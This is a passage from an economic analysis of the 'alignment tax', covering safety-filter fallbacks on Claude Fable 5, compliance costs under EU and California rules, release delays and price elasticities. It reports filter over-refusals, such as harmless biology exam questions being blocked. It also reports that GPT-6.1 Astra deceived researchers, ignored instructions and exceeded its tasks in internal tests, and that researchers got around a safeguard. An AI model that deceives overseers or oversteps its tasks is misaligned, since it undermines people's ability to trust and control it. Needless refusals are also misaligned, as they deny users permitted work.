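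The loss has changed with each revision of the filter. At the end of June, after a government order had briefly taken Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic added a classifier to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get around the safeguards. The classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, measured the effect with its software engineering benchmark. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 completed 65.5% of the tasks in June, compared with 45.3% for the cheaper Opus 4.8. After the change, Fable 5 completed 54.8%, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Its lead fell by about half, but the June scores have margins of error of about six points, so the exact loss is uncertain.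 Its results on tasks from other professional services hardly changed.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with advice from outside experts and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain a lab result or help with a biology course. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

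The next version came in September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Part of this reduction came from allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. A filter can intervene less often because it is more accurate or because it forbids less, but only better accuracy lowers the alignment tax for a given standard of safety.

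The same announcement contains a rare direct measurement of the alignment tax. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, about 8% less. The gap understates the full tax because Mythos 5.1 has safeguards too, and the benchmark covers only one kind of work.

### Turning blocked requests into a price

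To enter fallbacks in the break-even formula, convert them into the price rise that customers would dislike as much. In the simplest version, multiply the share of requests that fall back by the share of their worth that is lost. If 5% of requests go to a model that is worth 40% less to the customer, the average loss is

0.05 × 0.40 = 2%

A fuller version allows for what the customer pays. Let q be the share of requests that fall back and ℓ the fraction of their worth that is lost. Let w be what a request is worth to the customer divided by its price, and let s be the saving on the bill for a fallback, also as a fraction of the price. Then

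price equivalent = q · (w·ℓ − s)

The simple version assumes that w is one and s is zero. But customers save money when Opus answers a request that was blocked on Fable 5, because Fable 5 costs twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in their guide for software developers, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, that Anthropic doesn't charge for the prompt if the filter blocks it before the model has written anything, and bills the second attempt as Opus. So s is roughly one half. If a request is worth twice its price to the customer, the price equivalent is 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 1.5%.

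A refusal is equivalent to a larger price rise than a fallback, because the customer saves the whole price but loses the whole value of the request. The price equivalent rises to 0.05 × (2 − 1), or 5%. Businesses that use Fable 5 through the API have to turn on the fallback for each request, and if they forget, they get a refusal instead. Any price rise to pay for running the filter must be added to these figures.

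The 40% is an illustration, and the true loss varies with the task. Opus 4.8 completed 31% fewer of Mercor's software tasks than Fable 5 did in June. The gap was only about 3% on a broader index of useful work compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The loss shrinks as the fallback model improves. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on the current version of that index, against 60 for Fable 5 with fallbacks. A customer whom the filter sends to Opus 5 may therefore lose nothing on general work, but a biologist still loses something, because Anthropic chose Opus 5 as the fallback partly for its weaker abilities in biology.

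### Why the average can mislead

An average performance loss of 2% can be spread evenly across customers or concentrated in a few. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers of equal size. If 5% of each customer's requests fall back, each loses 2%, and few will go to the trouble of switching suppliers. The average is also 2% if every request from 50 biology firms falls back and no others do, but those firms then lose 40% each, which gives them a strong reason to leave.

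With an elasticity of one, the constant-elasticity formula again predicts that concentrating the tax drives away fewer customers, about 14 instead of 20. But the formula assumes that even a tiny tax makes a few customers leave. Real customers have to test a new model and rewrite their software before they can switch, so they may ignore a small loss. If each customer leaves only when the loss exceeds 10%, the evenly spread tax drives away nobody and the concentrated one drives away all 50 biology firms. Estimates should therefore use separate values of t, and separate responses to it, for heavily affected groups.

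Fable 5's losses were concentrated in certain subjects. In June, Vals AI, another testing firm, scored the model twice, once with refused questions sent to Opus 4.8 and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Its overall index fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, found that the filter blocked all 15 exam questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

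This concentration also affects how much the August update matters. The update cut biology fallbacks by 85%, so the average tax fell sharply, but most of the benefit went to students and people with everyday health questions, who had lost little and were unlikely to change suppliers over it. A drug company working on molecular design gained almost nothing unless it could join one of Anthropic's access programmes for vetted users.

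### Errors in counting fallbacks

Published figures for how often Fable 5's filter intervened in June range from under 5% to 36%, mostly because people counted different things. Anthropic's figure of under 5% is a share of customers' sessions. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, and Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. The anonymous test's 36% came from 120 exam questions, half of them on biology, chemistry and medicine, and would have been much lower with fewer biology questions. Estimating t requires the mix of requests that a particular group of customers would send, and none of these samples has that mix.

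Anthropic's own figure comes from real use, but it measures the share of sessions with a fallback, not the share of requests affected. Bricken and colleagues explain that once a conversation falls back to the weaker model, its later turns stay with that model. If 95 sessions have ten requests each and no fallback, and five sessions have 200 requests each and fall back halfway through, only 5% of the sessions contain a fallback, but the weaker model answers 500 of the 1,950 requests, or 26%. The share of requests could also be well under 5% if fallbacks tend to come near the end of short conversations. Long sessions give the filter more chances to intervene, so the session figure probably understates the loss for customers who run the model on large projects.

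Some losses don't show up as fallbacks. At launch, Anthropic also reduced the quality of Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models without telling the user, so a customer would have noticed only worse answers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* objected that customers could no longer trust the model for such work and that the restriction protected Anthropic's market position. Within two days, Anthropic replaced the restriction with a filter that users could see. The objection about market position also complicates estimates of the alignment tax, because if a developer would keep a restriction for commercial reasons anyway, the lost performance isn't part of the tax that a safety requirement imposes.

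Fallback rates can also fall because the tax is driving customers away. If biologists give up on a model that keeps redirecting them, the share of flagged sessions goes down and the tax appears to shrink. To avoid this error, researchers should apply the filter to a sample of requests from before it was introduced, when the biologists were still using the model.

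## Measuring compliance costs and delay

A safety requirement can use up a developer's money and time even if the model performs just as well afterwards. Spending and delays are easier to observe than lost reasoning ability, but converting them into t takes some care, because an expense that one developer would barely notice could ruin another.

### Fixed costs and costs per use

Evaluations, documentation, audits and compliance staff are mostly fixed costs, which stay the same however many customers a model has. A filter that checks every request is a cost per use. Suppose a developer sells Q requests a year at a price of p, spends C a year on fixed compliance costs and spends c per request on safeguards. If it recovers all of this through higher prices and its sales hold steady, then

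t = C / (p·Q) + c / p

Here p·Q is the developer's yearly revenue, so the fixed part of the tax shrinks as the developer grows, while the part from per-use costs doesn't depend on size.

This example applies a compliance budget of $1.5 million a year to two developers. The larger developer has yearly revenue of $65 billion, roughly the level that *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported for Anthropic in August. The larger developer also spends $1 billion on training a model, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says is what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected frontier models to cost in 2024. The smaller developer is invented.

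| | Frontier developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Yearly revenue | $65 billion | $10 million |
| Compliance budget as a share of training cost | 0.15% | 30% |
| Compliance budget as a share of revenue | 0.002% | 15% |

The break-even formula should use compliance costs as a share of revenue, because customers respond to prices and not to training budgets. Most published estimates divide by training cost instead, which overstates the frontier developer's tax 65-fold in this example.

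Costs per use matter far more to a large developer. A safeguard that took 1% of the price of every request would cost the frontier developer $650 million a year, over 400 times its compliance budget. It would cost the small developer $100,000, much less than the paperwork.

A fixed cost can affect customers even if it never raises prices. In the standard economic model, a company already charges the price that earns it the most, and a higher fixed cost doesn't change that price. The company pays the cost out of its profits, or leaves the market if its profits are too small. If a small developer closes, all of its customers have to go elsewhere. This is one argument for the size thresholds in AI laws.

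### Estimates for the EU and California

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. It estimates the cost to developers of meeting the requirements that the European Parliament proposed during negotiations over the EU's AI Act. It compares this cost with the total investment needed to build a model, for models of different sizes, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

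| Operations used in training | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The investment grows 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost less than doubles. For the smallest model, The Future Society allowed €362,500 for internal evaluations, enough to pay five people San Francisco salaries for three months. It added about €101,000 for an outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system.

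The Future Society called these figures conservative, since the Parliament's draft was the strictest version then under negotiation. But it was arguing for stricter rules, and its method made compliance look less expensive. It divided the compliance cost by a development cost that included the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. This put GPT-4's cost at €457 million and the added cost of compliance at 0.22%. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives only $41 million for GPT-4's training run, which would make the same compliance cost between 2% and 3%. The European Commission also uses a lower figure, tens of millions of euros, for training a model with 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

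Other estimates put compliance at a much larger share of development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which examines how companies might get around the AI Act, cites earlier work that put the cost of compliance at up to €400,000 for a system or model and up to 17% of development costs. The €400,000 is less than half of the lowest total in the table. If both maximums describe the same project, it cost only about €2.4 million to develop. Most of the difference between 17% and 0.07% therefore comes from the size of the project, and the rest may come from the estimates covering different duties. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which The Future Society drew on, put a quality management system at about €330,000 and documentation at €20,000 to €30,000, but these figures are for "high-risk" applications such as AI for hiring, not for general-purpose models.

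Records of actual compliance costs would be better evidence than any of these forecasts, but they are likely to be scarce for a while. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties on new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for SB 53, California's law on frontier models, but complying with it should cost less than complying with the Parliament's draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier Californian bill would have required annual independent audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 requires no such audits and generally allows 15 days for reports, so its remaining requirements are largely documentation. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know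 About California's AI Safety Law* says the heavier duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. If documentation and quality management cost a company at that threshold about $400,000, close to The Future Society's figure, the tax would be 0.08% of revenue. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure from one law to another, but the actual cost would have to be more than ten times higher for the tax to reach 1%.

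Some of that money isn't a new cost either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, mostly without a legal obligation to do so.

A proposed mandate gives another sense of scale. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggested that every developer of a frontier model should also have to release a small open-weight "analog" of it, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, so that outside researchers could test safety methods on it. They priced an analog with 8 billion parameters as follows:

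| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training | $70,053 |
| Distillation from the frontier model | $12,290 |
| Safety training | $8,603 |
| Hosting for three years | $1,813 |
| Total | $92,759 |

That is about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model, and Upadhyay and colleagues doubled it to 0.2% to allow for staff. The allowance looks too small, since it would pay one researcher for less than three months at the top salary in The Future Society's estimate. But even if staff cost ten times as much, the total would be only about 1% of the training cost, and a much smaller share of revenue for a company of Anthropic's size. A bigger drawback, which the estimate omits, may be that each analog would be a new model that anyone could modify, so the mandate would itself add to the supply of substitutes, though weak ones.

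### The price of a delay

While a developer waits for permission to release a model, its customers keep using an older one. Delays, like fallbacks, count towards t as an equivalent price rise.

Falling prices give one way to estimate it. Du's estimate that AI prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026 implies that they fell by a factor of 2.9 each year. If a rule makes every new model arrive D days late, customers always face the prices of D days ago. Six years contain about 2,190 days, so

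t = 600^(D / 2190) − 1

A 30-day delay is then equivalent to a price rise of about 9%, and a 13-day delay is equivalent to a rise of about 4%. These are probably overestimates, because prices fell partly through cheaper ways of running existing models, which a rule about new releases wouldn't delay. Even if the true figure is half as large, a 30-day delay would be a far larger tax than any of the paperwork or Anthropic's newer filter.

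The formula applies when every release is delayed. A single delay raises the tax only until the model comes out. Most customers would not switch suppliers to avoid a two-week wait, but they might if they expected to always be a month behind.

Developers also lose money when a release is delayed. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, a developer with annual revenue of $65 billion gives up about $530 million by waiting 30 days. Large developers will therefore probably object much more to waiting periods than to documentation.

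### Three delays in 2026

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. This could delay a release by at most 30 days, or not at all if officials examine the model while the developer is still testing it.

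On 26 June, OpenAI announced that the government had asked it to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners (quoted in Willison, 2026). The public got access 13 days later, on 9 July. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model to go through such a process. The delay may have begun before the announcement, because *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (The News International, 2026) dates the restrictions to mid-June and calls the standoff "monthlong". OpenAI had itself planned a general release only "in the coming weeks", and nobody outside the company knows how soon it would have come without the request.

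OpenAI said that Terra, the middle model in the series, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. A customer waiting to switch from GPT-5.5 to Terra therefore paid double for 13 days, which adds about 3.6% to a year's bill at Terra's price.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision and gave safety as the reason. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had been due in October, but in internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier in September. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records that GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November,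 so the cancellation delayed customers' access to an improved model by perhaps a month.

No law required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1, so an estimate of a safety requirement's effect should leave this delay out, or at most count any extra delay the requirement would have added. Much of the delay may also not have been a tax on customers, because a business that gives a model control of its email and files has its own reasons not to want one that deceives people and exceeds its instructions.

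### How much of a lead a delay uses up

A delay matters more if substitutes are close behind. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, and their estimates differ.

Epoch AI's latest overall estimate of the lag is an average of four months for January to May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. When they instead required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The shorter figure seems more relevant to customers, who are unlikely to notice a difference that a statistical test can't detect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

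A more recent measurement, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), gives a smaller lead. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A US law could cover Amazon, so the Chinese model better indicates what a customer could get from outside the law's reach.

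The lag also depends on the kind of work. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for cybersecurity in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers can tune models to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more.

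The next table divides the two lengths of delay by each of these leads, using the midpoint where the source gives a range.

| Measure | Lead | Share used by 13 days | Share used by 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 20% | 47% |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | 14% | 32% |
| Epoch AI, average for early 2026 | 4 months | 11% | 25% |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 7% | 15% |
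| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8–10 months | 5% | 11% |

On the overall measures, a full 30-day wait uses up a quarter to a half of the lead. Reviewing every model for 30 days makes each release a month later than it would otherwise be, but the delays don't accumulate as long as the developer can train the next model while it waits.

These shares also depend on the open-weight developers keeping to their own schedules. If they rely on distillation from the best closed model, a late release holds them up too, so the lead shrinks by less than the delay. All of the measures compare models on public release. A developer with a better unreleased model therefore has a longer lead than they show, though its customers don't benefit until that model is on sale.

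### Do safety rules slow developers down?

OpenAI has warned of regulatory arbitrage, in which competitors gain from rules that bind American developers but not them. In a 2025 submission to the US government, it described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, it cooperated with the government's request but opposed making such previews permanent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*.

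In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri rejects this kind of argument. He maintains that safety rules slow developers little and that well-designed ones often help them, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He also argues that countries that give up safety for speed won't gain a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

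The estimates above support Abiri on the cost of compliance. On any of them, the kinds of evaluations and documents that the EU and California require cost a frontier developer well under 1% of its revenue, so a Chinese competitor would probably gain little from that cost. His stronger claim, that regulation speeds up innovation, has less support. He relies on companies' own reports and on research into environmental rules, including a review which concluded that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. That finding is reassuring for regulators, but it doesn't show that regulation benefits developers.

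OpenAI has the better case on waiting periods. A mandatory 30-day wait before each release could erase a quarter or more of a developer's lead over open-weight models. Abiri's evidence that leads are short strengthens this case, since 30 days is a larger share of a shorter lead. He could reply that a lead that will vanish within months isn't worth protecting. That may be right for national security, where what matters is who will be ahead in ten years. It is less convincing for the number of unsafe systems in use, because customers choose among the models available today, and even a temporary lead gives them a reason to stay with a covered model.

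However, the lead matters only to customers who need the best model. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, can already do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Customers with that sort of work could have switched before any delay.

The lag also provides a crude test of OpenAI's warning. If the rules so far had slowed covered developers much, open-weight models should have caught up. Instead, Epoch AI's measurements show that the lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026, after the EU's duties had taken effect. Too much else changed over those years for this to prove that the duties caused no delay, and the Commission wasn't yet enforcing them. But any slowdown they caused was too small to outweigh whatever else was keeping the closed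 developers ahead.

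## Estimating how buyers respond to price

The break-even formula requires values for the alignment tax and for ε, the group elasticity, which describes how buyers respond when prices rise across all covered systems. Economists have mostly measured narrower responses, such as how buyers respond when one host or one developer changes its price. Those estimates run from about 0.8 to 1.9, again ignoring the minus sign, and the group elasticity is probably much lower.

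### Hosts that sell the same model

Demirer and colleagues based their estimate of just above one on data from companies that host the same open-weight models. Their 32,539 observations from OpenRouter each cover one host, one model and one day. They related the number of tokens the host handled to its price, its speed, the delay before its answers begin and the longest prompt it accepts.

The estimated elasticity depends on which hosts are compared. Across all models on the same date, it was only 0.55. Better models cost more and also attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. Among hosts of the same model, the elasticity was 1.08. Controlling for lasting differences between hosts and daily swings in each model's popularity raised it to 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so the data are consistent with elasticities from about 0.7 to 1.5.

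Unless a customer names a host, OpenRouter's software picks one, partly by price, so the estimate may overstate how closely customers watch prices. Hosts of the same model also sell nearly the same thing, so customers should switch between them more readily than between different models. The estimate of 1.1 is therefore closer to a ceiling than to a typical value, and Demirer and colleagues say the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller.

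The time firms take to adjust has the opposite effect. They may need months to decide how much AI to use and which model to build on, so their reaction to a recent price change is a poor guide to their reaction to a price that stays high for years, as it normally would under a safety requirement.

### One developer's products

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) estimated how customers choose between developers, using data from 24 August 2025 to 22 February 2026. Developers rarely change a model's price after launch, and such changes made up only 0.02% of the price variation in the data. This left little evidence of how a model's sales respond to its price, so Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers, which turned 53 models into 20 products. The average price of a tier does change over time, and these changes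 made up about 23% of the variation.

The average elasticity for a tier was 0.78. A tier's average price partly depends on customers' choices, because it falls when they shift to a cheaper model within the tier, even if no developer has changed a price. To address this problem, Lisk predicted each tier's price from the competition it faced, such as the number of rival products and their quality ratings. The method fails if competition is related to sales other than through price, for example if developers launch new models wherever demand is already growing. Leaving out the weeks in which a tier's line-up changed gave a similar elasticity of 0.84.

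An elasticity below one is odd for a company that wants to maximise its current profit, because it could raise its price, sell less and still take in more money. Lisk suggests that developers charge less than they could to win users, who then find it hard to leave. That is plausible in a young industry, but the estimate could also be below one because the method underestimated how sensitive customers are to price.

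The study's firmer result is that products compete mainly within their own group, open or proprietary. When the price of one product rose by 1%, use of another product in the same group rose by 0.126% on average, while use of a product in the other group rose by 0.008%, a ratio of about 15. When Lisk repeated the estimate on resampled weeks, the ratio ranged from 10 to 49, so its exact size is uncertain. But even a ratio of 10 would mean that customers seldom switch between open and proprietary models because of price.

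### A discount in the summer of 2026

From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenRouter's customers could buy Terra and Luna, the middle and smallest models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, at half price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that average daily use rose to 5.6 times its earlier level for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna.

The total price cut was more than half because the discount applied on top of a cut to OpenAI's own list prices. On 30 July, OpenAI lowered those prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*). The table starts from the launch prices Willison quotes, in dollars per million prompt tokens. Completion prices fell in the same proportions.

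| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| List price from 30 July | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Price with the discount | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Total cut | 60% | 90% |
| Increase in daily use | 5.6-fold | 13.8-fold |
| Implied elasticity | 1.9 | 1.1 |

With a constant elasticity, the implied value is

ε = ln(new use / old use) / ln(old price / new price)

For Terra this is ln(5.6) / ln(2.5), or 1.9, and for Luna it is ln(13.8) / ln(10), or 1.1. Assuming that both prices had only halved would give 2.5 and 3.8. The cut was only 50% for the first three days, and allowing for that raises the estimates to about 2.0 and 1.3.

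There is good evidence that price caused much of the increase. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, was released on the same day as the other two but stayed at full price, and its use rose by only 11%. Sol's use also jumped when it got a 50% discount on 17 August.

The size of the effect is much less certain. All three models had gone on sale on 9 July, so the baseline covers less than three weeks of sales of new products. When the discount ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, but their daily use over the next six days averaged 38% more than during the discount. Only about 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the discounted models kept using them, so OpenRouter infers that those who stayed were far larger than the typical customer. If a few large accounts can raise total use even after the price doubles, they could also have produced a good part of the original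 jump.

Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three quarters of that gain came from other developers. Most of those developers still handled more tokens than before, so some of the increase was new use.

How buyers respond to a discount is also a poor guide to how they would respond to a tax, because a discount attracts different customers. A 90% cut brings in people who want to experiment or have a large job they would never run at full price. The customers who matter for a safety requirement already pay full price and must decide whether avoiding an extra few percent is worth the trouble of switching.

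### From one product to all closed models

In each of these cases, one seller's price changed while most others stayed the same. A safety requirement raises the price of every closed model it covers, so customers can't avoid the increase by switching between those models.

Lisk doesn't report a group elasticity, but the published coefficients imply one. The figures in the rest of this subsection are new calculations from those coefficients, not results from the study. They depend on data through February 2026 and an assumed market size.

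The study uses a nested logit model, a standard way of describing choices among products that fall into groups. It has two main coefficients. The price coefficient, α, is −0.211. The grouping coefficient, σ, is 0.78, on a scale where zero means that the groups make no difference and values near one mean that customers switch almost entirely within their group. If one product's price changes, its elasticity is

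α · [1/(1 − σ) − σ/(1 − σ) · (its share of the group) − (its share of the market)]

The term 1/(1 − σ) is about 4.5. It magnifies the response because customers can easily move to a similar product. When every product in the group becomes dearer by the same percentage, nobody gains by switching within the group, so the magnifying term drops out. What remains is

group elasticity = α · (1 − S)

where S is the group's share of the whole market. Closed models handled 78.7% of the tokens in the sample. Lisk assumed that the products observed on OpenRouter make up half of the relevant market, which gives S = 0.787 × 0.5, or 0.39. The group elasticity is then −0.211 × (1 − 0.39), or about −0.13.

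At that value, if developers passed on a 10% tax in full, the use of closed models would fall by about 1.2%. At 0.78, the elasticity for a single tier, it would fall by 7%.

The model also predicts where the lost use goes, assuming that departing customers split among the remaining options in proportion to market share. Open models have 11% of the market and the option of leaving OpenRouter has 50%, so open models receive 0.11/0.61, or about 18%, of the lost use. The 18% depends on that assumption, because nobody observed these customers moving.

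The assumed market size affects the two results differently. Lisk re-estimated the coefficients under other assumptions, which allows the same calculation for each:

| Assumed share of the market outside OpenRouter | Elasticity of one tier | Group elasticity | Lost use that goes to open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.10 | 0.12 | 30% |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.13 | 18% |
| 60% | 1.21 | 0.08 | 12% |

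The group elasticity stays close to 0.1 in every row, while the share going to open models more than doubles from the bottom row to the top. At an outside share of 67%, σ exceeds one, so the model no longer makes sense.

"Outside OpenRouter" also covers different choices. A customer might buy the same closed model directly from its developer, run an open model on its own computers, or stop using AI for the task. A customer who buys directly still pays the tax and uses a covered system, so counting that customer as lost makes the group elasticity too high. A customer who runs an open model privately has moved to a substitute, so the 18% may be too low.

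### How much the group elasticity could vary

The calculation assumes that the requirement covers every closed model and no open ones. Suppose instead that it misses closed developers with a tenth of closed-model use, perhaps because they are small or foreign. If c is the covered fraction of the group, the elasticity for covered models becomes

α · [(1 − c)/(1 − σ) + c · (1 − S)]

With c at 0.9, this is −0.21 instead of −0.13. The destinations of the lost use change even more. About 39% of it now goes to the exempt closed models and 11% to open ones, so half goes to substitutes. In total, about four times as much use moves to substitutes as before. A small gap in the coverage of closed models could therefore matter more than the existence of open ones.

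The market shares are also out of date. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that use of open-weight and Chinese models rose sharply in the eighteen months after January 2025. If closed models had a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens and the coefficients stayed the same, the group elasticity would be 0.18 and open models would receive 43% of the lost use. But the coefficients would probably change, because customers who have already tried an open model should find it easier to use one again.

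Other methods give higher values. In a simpler version of Lisk's model that ignores the division between open and closed models, α is −0.534, which implies a group elasticity of 0.32. The version with groups fits the evidence on switching better, but its low figure depends heavily on that division.

A survey of chatbot users gives a higher estimate still. Of 69 paying ChatGPT subscribers surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), about 44% said they would keep their plan after a 25% price rise, 22% would choose a cheaper one, 20% would go to a rival company, and 14.5% would give up AI tools. If competitors raised their prices too, most of those going to a rival would gain nothing by moving. Counting only the people who would give up AI tools gives an elasticity of ln(1/0.855) / ln(1.25), or 0.7.

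That figure represents ten people answering a hypothetical question, and chatbot subscribers may behave differently from businesses that pay by the token. People also find it easier to threaten to cancel than to do it. Still, the survey is a reason not to treat 0.13 as settled. An estimate should cover values from about 0.1 to at least 0.7, and it should not count a person who gives up AI altogether as adding an unsafe system.

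### Why customers paid more for closed models

Customers' behaviour in 2025 supports the lower end of that range. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter's records from May to September and found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens and earned 96% of revenue. Yet open models cost 87% less, averaging $0.23 per million tokens against $1.86, and scored about 90% as high on a graduate-level science test.

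Customers don't always switch to a model that is both better and cheaper. The open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 was used far more. After adjusting for price and, in most versions of their analysis, test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones. They calculated that moving customers from closed models to better and cheaper open ones would have cut the average price by about 70%.

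Since OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most, customers elsewhere may be even more attached to closed models. The records leave out companies that run open models on their own machines. Nagle and Yue argue that security-conscious companies also tend to buy closed models directly from the developer, which partly offsets this gap.

A small tax could still have an effect even if the average price gap is large. A large gap shows that most customers have strong reasons to stay, but a sizeable minority could still be close to leaving, and those are the customers who would leave over an extra 2%. Knowing why customers stay helps us judge how large that minority might be.

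### Switching costs, security and habit

Nagle and Yue list possible reasons but can't tell how much each one contributes. One prominent reason is switching costs. Companies adjust their instructions and software to the quirks of a particular model, and they have to redo much of that work for another. "It's not going to be trivial to switch to an open model," Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* Nagle expects switching to be costly in the short run even where it saves money later.

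Firms' behaviour fits this account. In Demirer and colleagues' data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the rest used one model for over 90% of their work. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet among customers almost one for one and had little effect on the use of other developers' models.

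A smaller switching cost comes from how companies charge for long conversations. A host keeps a processed copy of the earlier text, called a cache, and charges much less to reuse it than to process the text again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) examined the cost of moving a conversation of 100,000 tokens from a DeepSeek model to a Qwen model. The new host split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens, and its ordinary input price was about 20 times the old host's price for cached text. Together, these differences would make the text about 28 times as expensive as at the old host, though the measured increase was smaller.

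But this cost comes from switching models in the middle of a conversation. When neither host had a cache, Qwen cost 44% less than DeepSeek for the same text. Customers could avoid most of the penalty by finishing the current conversation first. Caches should therefore delay a switch by hours or days, while rebuilding a company's software around another model could delay it by months.

Security, reliability and legal responsibility may give customers stronger reasons to stay with closed models. Nagle told Eastwood that companies have valid concerns about all three and find them easier to settle with a closed model. If the model fails, customers can hold an established developer responsible, which they may not be able to do with a small hosting company. Taboga makes a similar point about trust in contracts, and adds that customers often buy a whole service, with the model bundled into other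 products. A safety requirement wouldn't weaken these reasons, and might strengthen them if customers value the required testing and documentation.

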